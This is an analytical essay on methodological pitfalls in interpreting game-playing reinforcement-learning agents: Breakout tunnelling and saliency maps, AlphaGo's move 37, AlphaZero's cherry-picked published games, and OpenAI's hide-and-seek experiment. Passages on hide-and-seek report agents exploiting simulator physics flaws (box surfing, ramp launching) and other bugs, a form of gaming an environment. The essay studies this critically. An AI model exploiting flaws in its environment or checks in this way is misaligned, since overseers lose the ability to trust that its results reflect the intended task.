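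The agents did much better with new starting angles. The 2019 *Toybox* paper describes 72 of these, spaced five degrees apart. The agents returned the ball and scored from almost all of them, even though they had probably never encountered many of the angles in training. They failed when the ball was launched horizontally, but no player could score from that start, because the game has no gravity and the ball bounces between the side walls forever. The stronger agent also had some trouble with vertical launches. It sometimes kept hitting the ball with the exact centre of the paddle, so the ball went straight up and down and the score didn't change.

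The team tested for tunnelling by removing all but one brick from a column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel. They repeated this for every brick in the wall and timed how long the agent took to hit each one. An agent that exploits tunnels should hit the last brick quickly wherever the unfinished tunnel is.

Neither agent reliably aimed for the unfinished tunnel. Wherever it was, the agent trained for 10 million steps tended to send the ball to the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million preferred the centre column. The stronger agent cleared the bricks in one central column very quickly, and was somewhat slower in the next column to the left and in part of the upper left. The other bricks all took about as long as each other. The team concluded that the third requirement was "completely unsupported", since each agent was good at making only one particular tunnel.

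Hitting the same part of the wall repeatedly will eventually make a hole in it. An agent that tends to hit one spot may therefore dig a tunnel in nearly every ordinary game, and a clip of it doing so would be typical. But the agent would not be aiming for a tunnel, just as the imaginary robot arm was not checking its work.

The test doesn't show why the agents failed. They may have been unable to recognise the gap, to steer the ball towards it, or both. The first test suggests that their aim was uneven, and a person who understood tunnels but could only aim well at the centre of the wall would also have failed. The sample was small, with one agent for each length of training. Two failures refute the idea that strong Breakout players exploit tunnels in general, but they don't show how often training would produce an agent that does.

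Both agents were trained with PPO, not DQN. PPO adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, and it was developed after DeepMind's study. So the test does not contradict what Kumaran and Hassabis reported about their own agent, which may well have dug its tunnels as they described. The DQN that Zahavy and colleagues studied dug its tunnel on the left, which is consistent with a fixed habit but also with foresight, because the side of the wall is a good place to dig. Giving a saved DQN a wall with an unfinished tunnel in the middle or on the right would help to distinguish between these explanations.

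The Toybox team found similar surprises in other games. In Space Invaders, a player can shelter from enemy fire under any of three shields, so an agent that spends time beneath one may look as if it is hiding. When the team removed two or all three of the shields, their agent kept spending its time in the same places. In the maze game Amidar, enemies normally follow fixed loops. Another agent coped when they moved differently, but largely by using the jump button to get past them. Without that button, it died quickly unless the enemies kept to their usual routes, so it may have memorised those routes without learning to avoid enemies in general.

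### Heat maps of a "tunneling mode"

A clip shows what an agent does, and a saliency map seems to show why. It is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring a small patch of a game frame and checking how much the network's output changed. If π(I) is the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions for the original frame, and π(I′) is the list for the blurred one, the saliency of the patch is

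½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

or half the sum of the squared differences. They repeated this for patches all over the frame. A patch that makes no difference stays dark, and one that changes the scores a lot lights up. They drew a second map in the same way for the network's estimate of future reward.

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with the A3C algorithm, made saliency videos of three episodes, each 2,000 frames long, and noted the strategies and features that "stood out". In Breakout, the agent seemed to enter and leave a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next, whereas they had expected possible places for a tunnel to be salient from early in the game. In one of their images, the reward estimate depends little on any part of the wall. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall lights up and stays lit for another 70 frames.

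Their saliency maps could also provide evidence against an appealing explanation. In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, their agent often won with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching the game, they had thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But while the agent was lining up this shot, the map showed little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was carrying out a precise series of moves that happened to beat this very predictable opponent.

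A saliency image adds a second round of selection. Someone who has already picked an agent and an episode now picks a frame as well, and may also choose among several kinds of saliency map, and between the map for actions and the one for reward. Suppose a bright patch typically stays in one place for 70 frames. Three episodes of 2,000 frames each would then contain about 86 separate patches. If each patch had a 2 per cent chance of landing on the tunnel by coincidence, the chance that at least one did would be 82 per cent.

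A clip that shows a tunnel and a heatmap that highlights the tunnel are not independent pieces of evidence if somebody searched for a frame that matched the story, though readers may count them as such.

Averages over whole training runs are less prone to this problem. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, followed six training runs in Breakout. They used another kind of heat map, which gives each pixel of the image a share of the network's output, called its relevance. For the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, they compared the average relevance of the object's pixels with the average for the whole frame. The networks first came to rely on the ball, then on the paddle, and finally on the corners of the playing field, where they dug their tunnels. Lapuschkin and colleagues took this as a clear sign of "the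 unfolding of strategic behavior".

Their results suggest that this kind of training regularly produces tunnelling at the corners. Heat maps of ordinary games are poorly suited to showing whether the tunnelling is strategic in the stronger sense. In the same paper, the researchers used a more direct test on an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. When they cut the tag out, the classifier's confidence that the picture showed a horse fell sharply, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, its output changed from "car" to "horse".

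### Moving the bricks

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied a test of this kind to saliency maps of Breakout. They started with a frame in which the map highlighted the tunnel, which could easily suggest that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. Then they used Toybox to mirror the wall so that the tunnel was on the other side, and in a second version they mirrored the ball and paddle too. If the agent was responding to the tunnel itself, the highlighted area should have moved with it. In both versions, the pattern changed instead of moving with the tunnel.

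They also slid the bricks sideways by various distances. The tunnel became less salient when the bricks moved left and more salient when they moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they repeated the experiment with the ball and paddle moved to the far left, and the pattern still did not carry over. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location.

Atrey and colleagues distinguished such changes from the blurring used to produce a saliency map. Blurring distorts the image without changing the state of the game, so the network receives an image the game would never produce, and its reaction may mean little. Mirroring the wall changes the state of the game but keeps the tunnel, so it still tests the same idea. They also warned against interventions that change too much at once. If an experimenter moves the player to a new position and the agent acts differently,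 it may be hard to tell which of the many resulting differences was responsible.

To make claims testable, they proposed that researchers write them in a standard form: a *concept* is salient, so the agent has learned a *representation*, resulting in a *behaviour*. In this form, the claim about tunnels is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partially complete tunnel, resulting in moving the paddle to hit the ball towards it. The form separates three claims that a caption such as "the agent aims for the tunnel" combines. The heat map is direct evidence only for the first. The second is a guess about what happens inside the network, and the third describes behaviour that an observer can count.

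Atrey and colleagues formed the hypotheses in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, two of which concerned Amidar, by watching several episodes and noting "atypical, interesting or popular behaviors". This cherry-picking was harmless because they used the episodes only to decide what to test.

In the first, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, and the agent might have been using it to find its way around the maze. The researchers froze the score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it to zero now and then, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward in every case, usually because it died earlier, so the score evidently affected its play. But the score's saliency hardly changed between conditions and was only weakly correlated with the loss of reward.

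From watching the game, the researchers formed a second hypothesis, that enemies became more salient as they came closer because the agent had learned to avoid them. They measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames and found little or no consistent relationship. When they moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations were all close to zero. Measuring every frame would have been enough to reject this hypothesis, even without moving the enemies.

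The Amidar score experiment also limits what the Breakout result can show. If an agent's behaviour can change while its saliency map stays the same, then a change in the map need not mean a change in behaviour. The mirrored wall shows that the original heat map was not a response to tunnels in general, and so was poor evidence that the agent aims at them. On its own, it does not prove that the agent would have missed the mirrored tunnel. The earlier test with one remaining brick is stronger evidence about behaviour because it measured where the ball went, but it used different agents, since Atrey and colleagues had trained theirs with the A2C algorithm.

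They also surveyed how other researchers had used saliency maps. Out of 90 papers, 11 used the maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as showing where the agent's attention was, and 40 also offered an explanation of what the agent had learned or was doing. Only three came with further experimental evidence. For one, this was just more saliency maps from other runs of the game. For the other two, the researchers had altered the image to see how the agent reacted.

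Some of the claims were so loosely worded that it was hard to imagine how to test them. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a network playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is easy to check whether the agent shoots at divers, but much harder to say what would count as evidence that it had not misunderstood them. Atrey and colleagues recommended using saliency maps to explore what an agent might be doing, not to explain its behavior.

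### Tests since then

The closest later parallel comes from Pong. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe saliency maps of PPO agents that highlight the ball and both paddles. Earlier experiments had found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle, which gives away the ball's height because the computer opponent moves up and down with the ball. When researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents played worse. An observer who saw only the maps would naturally conclude that the agent was following all the relevant objects.

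Blüml and colleagues built more than 200 such variations on Atari games, most of which should make the game no harder, or even easier, for a person. In one version of Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars have stopped. The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, using 30 episodes per game for each agent. All of the agents scored lower on the altered games, although IMPALA still scored above the level of human experts on average. In a separate study of 128 people on 15 games, the players adapted far better than the agents did.

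Scores on altered games can show that an agent relies on a shortcut, but they don't test a specific claim, such as the one about tunnelling, unless somebody designs the change for that purpose. Other researchers have worked on improving saliency maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that work on reinforcement-learning agents has used these maps mainly as exploratory tools, and proposes measuring systematically how an agent's attention develops during training. This would replace the chosen frame with a full record of what is salient, but that record still wouldn't establish the agent's reasons.

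*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) raises a more basic problem, that nobody can check an explanation without knowing the true mechanism. It points out that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps in only one case, where they had planted the answer themselves. They added pixels to the top of the screen that revealed a strong player's next move, and trained agents on those frames. The 2026 paper proposes a version of the Atari console whose workings are completely known, so that researchers can compare an explanation with what happens inside the machine.

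A simpler experiment would be enough to test the tunnel claim. Blüml and colleagues change the original games by writing directly to their memory, which the Toybox team considered too laborious in 2018. The same technique should now let researchers give a DQN the original Breakout with one brick left in a column and count how often the agent hits that brick first.

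## AlphaGo's move 37 and AlphaZero's ten published chess games

A year after DeepMind's Breakout video supported a claim of foresight, a single move by AlphaGo, another of the company's programs, persuaded its human opponent that the program was creative. AlphaGo plays Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 361 points and try to surround the most territory. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four.

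On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo turned away from a group of stones in the lower half of the board and put a black stone just beneath a lone white one. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a report by Cade Metz in *Wired* that the commentators could not begin to judge the move. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the year before, said he had never seen a human play it. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

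### One chance in ten thousand

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible continuations. The policy network, which first learned from thousands of expert games, suggested moves. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. The search concentrated on moves the policy network rated as likely, but AlphaGo could still choose an unlikely move if it led to good enough positions. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human player would choose move 37 at one in ten thousand.

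DeepMind's web page *AlphaGo* gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used". This is the estimated chance that a human would play the move, but the page leaves out "by a human", so a reader could easily take the figure for the chance that AlphaGo would play it, or for a measure of how brilliant it was. A low probability doesn't show that a move is brilliant, because experts hardly ever play terrible moves either, and a network trained on their games should rate many blunders as equally unlikely.

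A human could play moves with a one-in-10,000 chance much more often than once in 10,000 moves, because many points on the board can each have that chance. If 200 empty points each had it on every turn, a player would choose one of them on 2 per cent of turns, or about twice in a game where they place 100 stones. To find out how unusual move 37 was for AlphaGo, someone would need the same figure for every move it made in the match. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a running account of the match, credited the program with "a number of creative moves" in that game, but only move 37 became famous.

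AlphaGo's win doesn't show that move 37 was good, since it won three other games without it. A team with the saved program could test the move by playing a thousand games from the position just before it, half with move 37 and half with the move a human would most likely have chosen. The difference in results would show how much better or worse move 37 was, at least between two players of AlphaGo's strength.

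In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey points out that AlphaGo learned the value of moves like move 37 by playing against itself, and that another training run might not have explored them, even with the same human games. So Lee's remark applied to one trained program, not to the method.

AlphaGo lost two games later, in game four. Midway through, it led by roughly ten points, normally a safe margin at this level, according to Go Magic's *The Story of AlphaGo*. Then Lee found move 78 and went on to win. DeepMind puts the chance of that move at one in ten thousand too. A clip of game four alone would have shown a program losing from a winning position, but the match was public and viewers could see all five games.

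Move 37 shows that a program trained partly on human games can choose a move that experts would have dismissed, and win. Lee's contrast between calculating probabilities and being creative is harder to defend, because AlphaGo chose move 37 with the same networks and the same kind of search as all its other moves, including the ones that lost game four.

### Ten games out of 1,300

In December 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without human games to copy. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. The paper, released before peer review, ended with the moves of ten "example games",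 all of which AlphaZero won.

The team gave no rule for choosing these games, but the choice can't have been random. Ten games drawn at random from the match would include about three wins on average, and the chance that all ten would be wins is about 1 in 1.3 million.

The ten games were also less varied than their number suggests. They came from three openings, and six were from the Queen's Indian Defence. Two of those six reached the same position after White's sixteenth move, and by then Stockfish was already in trouble. The grandmaster Illescas (2018), who had worked on the Deep Blue chess computer, noted that Stockfish's bishop move on move 11 was a serious mistake, and that any opening book (a stored library of good early moves) would have given a different move. Stockfish was playing without one. AlphaZero had never trained against Stockfish, so it can't have learned this weakness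 in advance, but choosing AlphaZero's wins as examples tends to select games in which Stockfish went wrong.

The preprint also had a table of results from another 1,200 games. The team took the 12 openings most popular with human players and had the programs play 100 games from each, with AlphaZero as White in half of them. AlphaZero lost 24 games, 19 of them as Black. In one form of the Sicilian Defence, it won only three games as Black and lost seven. Counting both colours, it still won more games than it lost in every opening.

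| Match | Played | Won | Drawn | Lost | Games published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, normal starting position | 100 | 28 | 72 | 0 | 10, all wins |
| 2017, twelve set openings | 1,200 | 290 | 886 | 24 | None |
| 2018, normal starting position | 1,000 | 155 | 839 | 6 | 110 |

So DeepMind did report how many games were played, and a careful reader could find AlphaZero's losses in those totals. ChessBase (2017), a chess news site, listed three openings in which AlphaZero, playing Black, lost more games than it won. But readers could not see how it had lost, because the preprint did not include the moves of any game it lost.

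By the rule of three, AlphaZero's 100 games without a loss are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 3 per cent. The table shows that it lost 2 per cent of its games from the set openings, and at that rate about one 100-game match in eight would contain no losses.

### The complaint and the defence

The Register's *Checkmate*, published the same month, accused DeepMind of cherry-picking the ten games. It also criticized the company for releasing no code and none of the games AlphaZero lost at shogi. (AlphaZero lost eight, not ten as the article reported.) José Camacho Collados, an artificial intelligence researcher and international chess master, argued that scientific papers usually include examples where a system does badly, so that other researchers can understand it better and build on the work. DeepMind said it could not comment while the paper was being submitted for peer review.

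Other critics objected to the conditions of the match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, told Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that the programs had exactly one minute for every move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into teaching it to save time for critical positions, and the fixed time prevented it from doing so. Romstad also said that Stockfish had too little memory for the number of parallel searches it was running, and he expected many more draws under normal conditions. His objection concerns the base rate itself, because AlphaZero won 28 per cent of its games against Stockfish with these settings and could have won a different share with others.

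The choice to publish ten wins can reasonably be defended. The preprint introduced a new method, and its main claim, that AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, depended on the totals, not the examples. Ten spectacular games also show how the program differs from older ones better than ten average games would, since most of those would be draws. Silver and colleagues called the games examples and did not describe them as typical. Even if they had printed all 100 games, critics could still have asked for the other 1,200, and then for the 44 million that AlphaZero played against itself in training.

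This justifies printing only ten games in the paper, but not withholding the rest. The moves of a chess game are about a thousand characters long, so all 1,300 games would fit in a file smaller than many photographs. The defence also works better for claims about strength than for claims about style, because readers could judge how AlphaZero played only from the ten wins.

After seeing AlphaZero's published games, Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped the world champion Magnus Carlsen prepare for matches, told Klein (2017), in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess and felt that now he knew. The chess blogger Mackenzie wrote that AlphaZero was winning by "playing incredible brilliancies" and giving up pieces for advantages that were hard to define. Michael Adams, an English grandmaster, was more careful, telling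 Doggers that the two games he had seen were spectacular and that he wanted to see more.

In the game that Illescas analysed first, AlphaZero let Stockfish take a knight on move 19 and did not immediately try to win it back. It slowly built an attack on the king until, around move 36, Stockfish had to return the material. Illescas called the sacrifice a long-term strategy that only humans had used before. He also noted that Komodo, another conventional program, detected White's advantage after some calculation, while Stockfish still rated the position as balanced.

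A sacrifice looks like deep foresight in a game that AlphaZero won, but the same sacrifice might look like a failed gamble in a draw. Suppose AlphaZero had given up a piece in 30 of the 100 games, winning ten of those and drawing 20. Anyone who saw only the ten wins would think that its sacrifices always worked. Readers needed the 72 draws to check this, and DeepMind had published none of them.

### A thousand new games

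The reviewed paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2018. It reports a new match of 1,000 games in which each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish also had far more memory and its stored tables of endgame positions. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that Stockfish finally came out ahead when it had thirty times as long to think as AlphaZero.

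This time the team released many more games and labelled the favourites. *AlphaZero*, the blog post that went with the paper (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), let readers download 20 chess games "chosen by Grandmaster Matthew Sadler", or a larger set of 210. For shogi, it offered ten games chosen by the champion Yoshiharu Habu and a set of 100. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) reported that 110 of the 210 chess games came from the main match, while the other 100 started from openings used in a computer chess championship. McGourty wrote that people could now see AlphaZero draw and even lose, and one of the five games that Sadler explained on video was a draw.

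Sadler's ten favourites came first in each group, so a reader who wanted to know how AlphaZero usually played could leave them out. The remaining 190 games were not the full record, because DeepMind kept back 890 games from the main match, and it did not explain on its download page how it had chosen the ones it released. Some readers may have missed this, since the introduction to chess writer Albert Silver's 2018 article, *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, used the phrase "all the games of the match", although he later gave the number as 210 out of 1,000.

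A sample of 110 games is small for studying weaknesses. If DeepMind had drawn them at random, there would have been about a 50 per cent chance that they included none of the six losses. The games from championship openings were more useful for this purpose, because many of those openings favour one side from the start, and Silver and colleagues noted that both programs lost more games from them.

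### What readers could count, and what they could not test

In *Science*, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaZero had sacrificed pieces for a long-term advantage "in several games". They took this as a sign that it judged positions more flexibly than older programs, which follow fixed rules. They did not say out of how many games, but readers could now work out a total for themselves.

Testing whether AlphaZero's sacrifices show foresight would first require a definition of a long-term sacrifice. One might count if a player stays at least three pawns' worth of material behind for ten moves in a row without being checkmated or resigning. A short program could apply this rule to both players in all 210 games and compare AlphaZero's wins with its draws and losses. If Stockfish fell behind in material as often as AlphaZero did, the rule would be picking up ordinary losing positions and would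 need tightening. If AlphaZero's sacrifices were as common in draws as in wins, they would be a real part of its style but weaker evidence of foresight.

The team also trained AlphaZero more than once and reported similar performance in all the runs. This suggests that its playing strength didn't depend on the random seed, but its style still might have, since equally strong programs can play quite differently. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero, provides a little evidence on style. Pete observed that both programs often push a single pawn deep into the opponent's half, where it restricts the other side's pieces. A habit shared by two separately trained programs probably comes from the method and not from one lucky run.

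Answering other questions required running the program, and DeepMind published only an outline of the code, not the trained network. Someone who suspected that AlphaZero gave up a knight because the enemy king was exposed could not move the king to safety and see whether it still gave up the knight, or rerun the original position to see how often it made the same choice. The paper illustrated the search in one position, from the first of the 20 selected games, where AlphaZero considered one pawn move but played another after a longer search. Readers could not check how often extra search changed its choice in other positions.

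Some people outside DeepMind had access to more evidence. For *Game Changer*, a book about AlphaZero's chess, Sadler and Regan (2019) used unpublished games and the program's evaluations of positions, and DeepMind's researchers ran test games and test positions for them. They proposed several hypotheses about AlphaZero's style, then looked for evidence in its games against Stockfish. Readers could follow their reasoning and replay the games printed in the book, but could not run AlphaZero on a new position to test a different explanation.

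Outsiders also could not see how the style had developed, because DeepMind released chess games only from the fully trained program. Diego Rasskin Gutman, a scientist whose comments appear alongside Illescas's article, wanted DeepMind to release all the training games, starting with the first random ones, to show how AlphaZero had learned to tell good play from bad.

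## OpenAI's hide-and-seek video

OpenAI published its hide-and-seek experiment in September 2019 and showed play from every stage of training, which DeepMind had not done with AlphaZero's chess games. In the video, small figures chase each other around an arena, build forts from boxes, use ramps to climb into them, and eventually ride on the boxes. The figures have oversized heads, bright eyes and wide smiles. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the programmers wanted the agents to be easy to observe and to suit a playful game.

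Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) described the experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*. An autocurriculum is a series of challenges that competing agents create for each other, since each side's successful strategies give the other new problems. The paper supplements the video with statistics from training and five separate tests of what the agents had learned, so readers can check much more than in the Breakout case.

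### The game and its six stages

The game takes place in a simulated arena with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, two ramps, three to nine boxes, and randomly placed walls. Agents can push boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 steps. The seekers can't move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the arena.

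Apart from a penalty for straying too far outside the play area, the reward depends only on who can see whom. After the preparation phase, the hiders get +1 while all of them are hidden and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp. OpenAI trained both teams by self-play, in which agents learn by competing against each other. It used PPO, the same algorithm that the Toybox team used for Breakout.

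| Stage | What the agents do | Episodes before it appears | Most relevant statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers follow | Early in training | Reward |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls | About 25 million | Boxes moved and locked during preparation |
| Ramp use | Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | Ramp movement |
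| Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them | About 110 million | Ramps locked during preparation |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million | Box movement, which is only indirect evidence |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their fort | About 458 million | Boxes locked during preparation |

Box surfing surprised the team, who had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. It works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself even when it isn't touching the ground, which a person standing on a crate could not do. If the agent grabs the box it is standing on, the box moves with it.

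### Tool use and intention

Baker and colleagues write that after 25 million episodes the hiders learn to "intentionally modify their environment", and that the seekers then learn "rudimentary tool use". They write in the abstract that many of the strategies require "sophisticated tool use and coordination".

"Tool use" can simply describe behaviour. If a seeker pushes a ramp to a wall and climbs over, it has used the ramp as a tool, and a program could count how often this happens. The word "intentionally" adds a claim about why the agent acted. The best evidence for that claim is that hiders move boxes during the preparation phase, when there is no reward, and benefit only later, so the forts were very unlikely to be accidents. But as with the tunnels in Breakout, training would reinforce box-moving whether or not the agent had any idea of a finished fort.

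The researchers were more cautious elsewhere. They called the results a proof of concept, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that he thought the agents were "so far from anything we would consider intelligent or sentient".

### Three seeds and their settings

The main results come from three training runs with different seeds. The paper plots their average and shows each run as a dotted line, which is better than showing only the best run, but it doesn't state how many of the three reached each stage. Even if all three reached surf defence, the method could still reach it in as few as 37 per cent of runs (the exact 95 per cent lower limit).

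The stages also depended on batch size, the amount of data used for each update of the network. The team measured it in chunks of ten steps and used 64,000 chunks by default. Halving that to 32,000 made little difference to how many episodes the agents needed to reach ramp defence. OpenAI reported in its post about the experiment that with 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached ramp defence in the episodes allowed. A team with less computing power might have concluded that hide-and-seek doesn't lead to ramp defence.

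The results also depended on details of the game and the training. When the researchers varied the arena less from episode to episode, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned to run around using boxes as movable shields instead. Progress was much slower if each agent had its own locks, or if the arena had too few of the long boxes useful for building walls. The part of the network that estimates future reward, which is used only in training, could see objects and players hidden from the agent. Without this extra information, training got stuck at ramp use.

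Readers can learn much more about when the strategies appear from the failures Baker and colleagues reported than from the video. But they did not report the share of episodes in which agents used each strategy, even for the final agents.

### What the statistics can show

To track the stages, the team measured how far agents moved boxes and ramps, and how many of each were locked at the end of the preparation phase and at the end of the game. These averages sometimes show how common a behaviour must have been. Suppose hiders locked an average of 1.8 of the two ramps during preparation. They must then have locked both in at least 80 per cent of games, because with a lower share the average would fall below 1.8 even if they locked one ramp in all the remaining games. An average of 1.0 would be much less informative, because the hiders could be locking one ramp in every game, leaving the other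 for the seekers, or both ramps in half the games and none in the rest.

No such calculation is possible for box surfing, because none of the statistics records whether an agent was standing on a moving box. Box movement increases when a seeker surfs, but also when it pushes a box across the floor. OpenAI acknowledged that such measurements can be ambiguous, noting for example that the distance an object moves doesn't show its direction.

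The hiders learned to lock the spare boxes, which is indirect evidence that surfing was common by then. If seekers had surfed in only one game per thousand, locking the boxes could have prevented surfing in at most one game per thousand, while using up preparation time in every game. Training would probably not have picked up such a small benefit. This argument isn't conclusive, because locked boxes may help hiders in other ways, and it can't provide a percentage. A single-player game like Breakout can't offer this kind of evidence, because it has no opponent that must adapt to a tunnel.

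### Surprising clips

OpenAI also showed several clips under the heading "Surprising behaviors". Packt Hub, a technology news site, reproduced the captions. In one clip, a hider endlessly runs away with a box. In another, hiders exploit the physics of contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area. Seekers learn to run at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launch themselves into the air. The list also includes box surfing, which is one of the six stages.

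The caption for the clip of endless running says this happens "in rare cases" when there is no penalty for leaving the play area. OpenAI did not say how rare, or whether it meant a few episodes or a few training runs. The final game had such a penalty, so the clip was not made under the same conditions as the main results. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, explains that early versions of the arena had no boundaries. The agents kept finding new bugs after the designers fixed this one.

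One clip of a flying seeker is enough to prove that the physics has a flaw, and the captions claim only that. But viewers who see these clips next to the six stages may assume that all the behaviours were equally common.

### Five tests of what the agents had learned

Baker and colleagues recognised that watching agents and tracking their rewards could not show what skills they had gained. So they took agents trained on hide-and-seek and continued training them on five new tasks:

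- **Object counting.** The agent can't move. It watches boxes go out of sight to the left or right and has to predict how many went each way.
- **Lock and return.** The agent has to find a box, lock it and go back to where it started.
- **Sequential lock.** The agent has to lock four boxes in an order it isn't told, using ramps to get from room to room.
- **Construction from a blueprint.** The agent has to put boxes on marked sites.
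- **Shelter construction.** The agent has to build a shelter around a cylinder.

If hide-and-seek had taught the agents general skills, they should have learned these tasks faster than other agents or ended up better at them. The team compared the hide-and-seek agents with networks that started from random values and with agents that had trained in a similar arena without opponents. That training used count-based exploration, which rewards agents for reaching situations they have rarely seen. Each comparison used three seeds.

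The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both alternatives on lock and return, sequential lock and the blueprint task. On object counting, they did slightly worse than the agents trained to explore. In shelter construction, they eventually reached the same score as the networks that started from random values, but took slightly longer.

The shelter result is the most striking because the hiders build shelters in the video. OpenAI wrote of the hide-and-seek agent that "from viewing its behavior, we know it has the latent skill" to move objects precisely and build a shelter, but that it could not use this skill in other contexts after a small amount of extra training. The researchers suggested that the agents had learned skills in an entangled form that was hard to adapt. They suspected that the better results on other tasks came from reusing what the network had learned about perceiving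 the arena, rather than skills such as building.

The researchers also repeated the tests with checkpoints from different stages of training. Agents from later stages tended to do better on the two tasks that tested navigation and memory, but performance on the two construction tasks was unrelated to how far the agents had progressed. So the hiders' progress from their first forts to surf defence did not make them better at building in other tasks.

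Poor transfer does not prove that the agents had no general understanding of tools. A person can be told to build a wall around the cylinder, but the agents could learn what a new task required only through rewards. A network that has become very good at one game can also be slow to change, whatever it has learned. Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike, but that it was unclear whether their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

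### Why a winning strategy may not transfer

Competition rewards strategies that work against the current opponents. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the end point of such training as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. If hiders lock all the ramps and boxes before building, the seekers may have no good response, and both sides' behaviour can stay the same for millions more games. But this stability shows only that the strategy suits this game, not what the hiders would do with a ladder or a sheet of plywood.

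By the time forts appear, the agents have played 25 million episodes of up to 240 steps, or about six billion steps. The episodes contain the same few kinds of objects in a huge number of arrangements. With that much practice, an agent could learn which pushes lead to a high reward in each kind of arrangement without learning the general idea that ramps are useful for getting over things.

The random layouts do rule out the simplest explanation, that the hiders repeat a fixed series of movements. Those movements would not build a fort when the walls and boxes are in new places each time. The hiders' skill must therefore be broader than the habit of the Breakout agents that mostly opened one column, but it may still not extend beyond the arena. Speaking to Quanta Magazine, the roboticist Marc Toussaint asked whether such work aims to produce agents for one niche or agents that can solve unfamiliar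 problems on the spot, as humans and other animals can.

An intervention could test for that ability without further training. Researchers could make some ramps too short to reach the top of a wall and add a new object tall enough to climb. A seeker that understood what ramps are for should ignore the short ones and at least sometimes try the new object. A seeker that had only learned to push ramps against walls would keep using the short ones.

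### Attempts to repeat the experiment

OpenAI released the code for the game and four of the test tasks, along with some saved policies. So unlike readers of the AlphaZero papers, outsiders can run trained agents and count what they do. The repository's description lists no training code or recorded episodes. In May 2024, a user asked on OpenAI's page for the project whether anyone could reproduce the training.

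A team in China had already replicated OpenAI's result, at least up to ramp defence. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) built their own large-scale training system and used the original game, network and settings. Their agents went through the first four stages up to five times faster than OpenAI's, and also reached ramp defence in an arena with twice the area. The replication was not fully independent, because the team included Yi Wu, who co-wrote the original paper. Mei and colleagues averaged their results on standard benchmark games over five seeds, but don't say how many seeds they used for hide-and-seek.

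Chen and colleagues, also working with Wu, used a simpler arena with one room, one box and one ramp. They too obtained the first four stages, both with ordinary self-play and with a new method that needed half as much experience. The new method often started games from situations where there was more to learn, such as a seeker already close to a wall. Neither team reported box surfing, the most famous behaviour in OpenAI's video.

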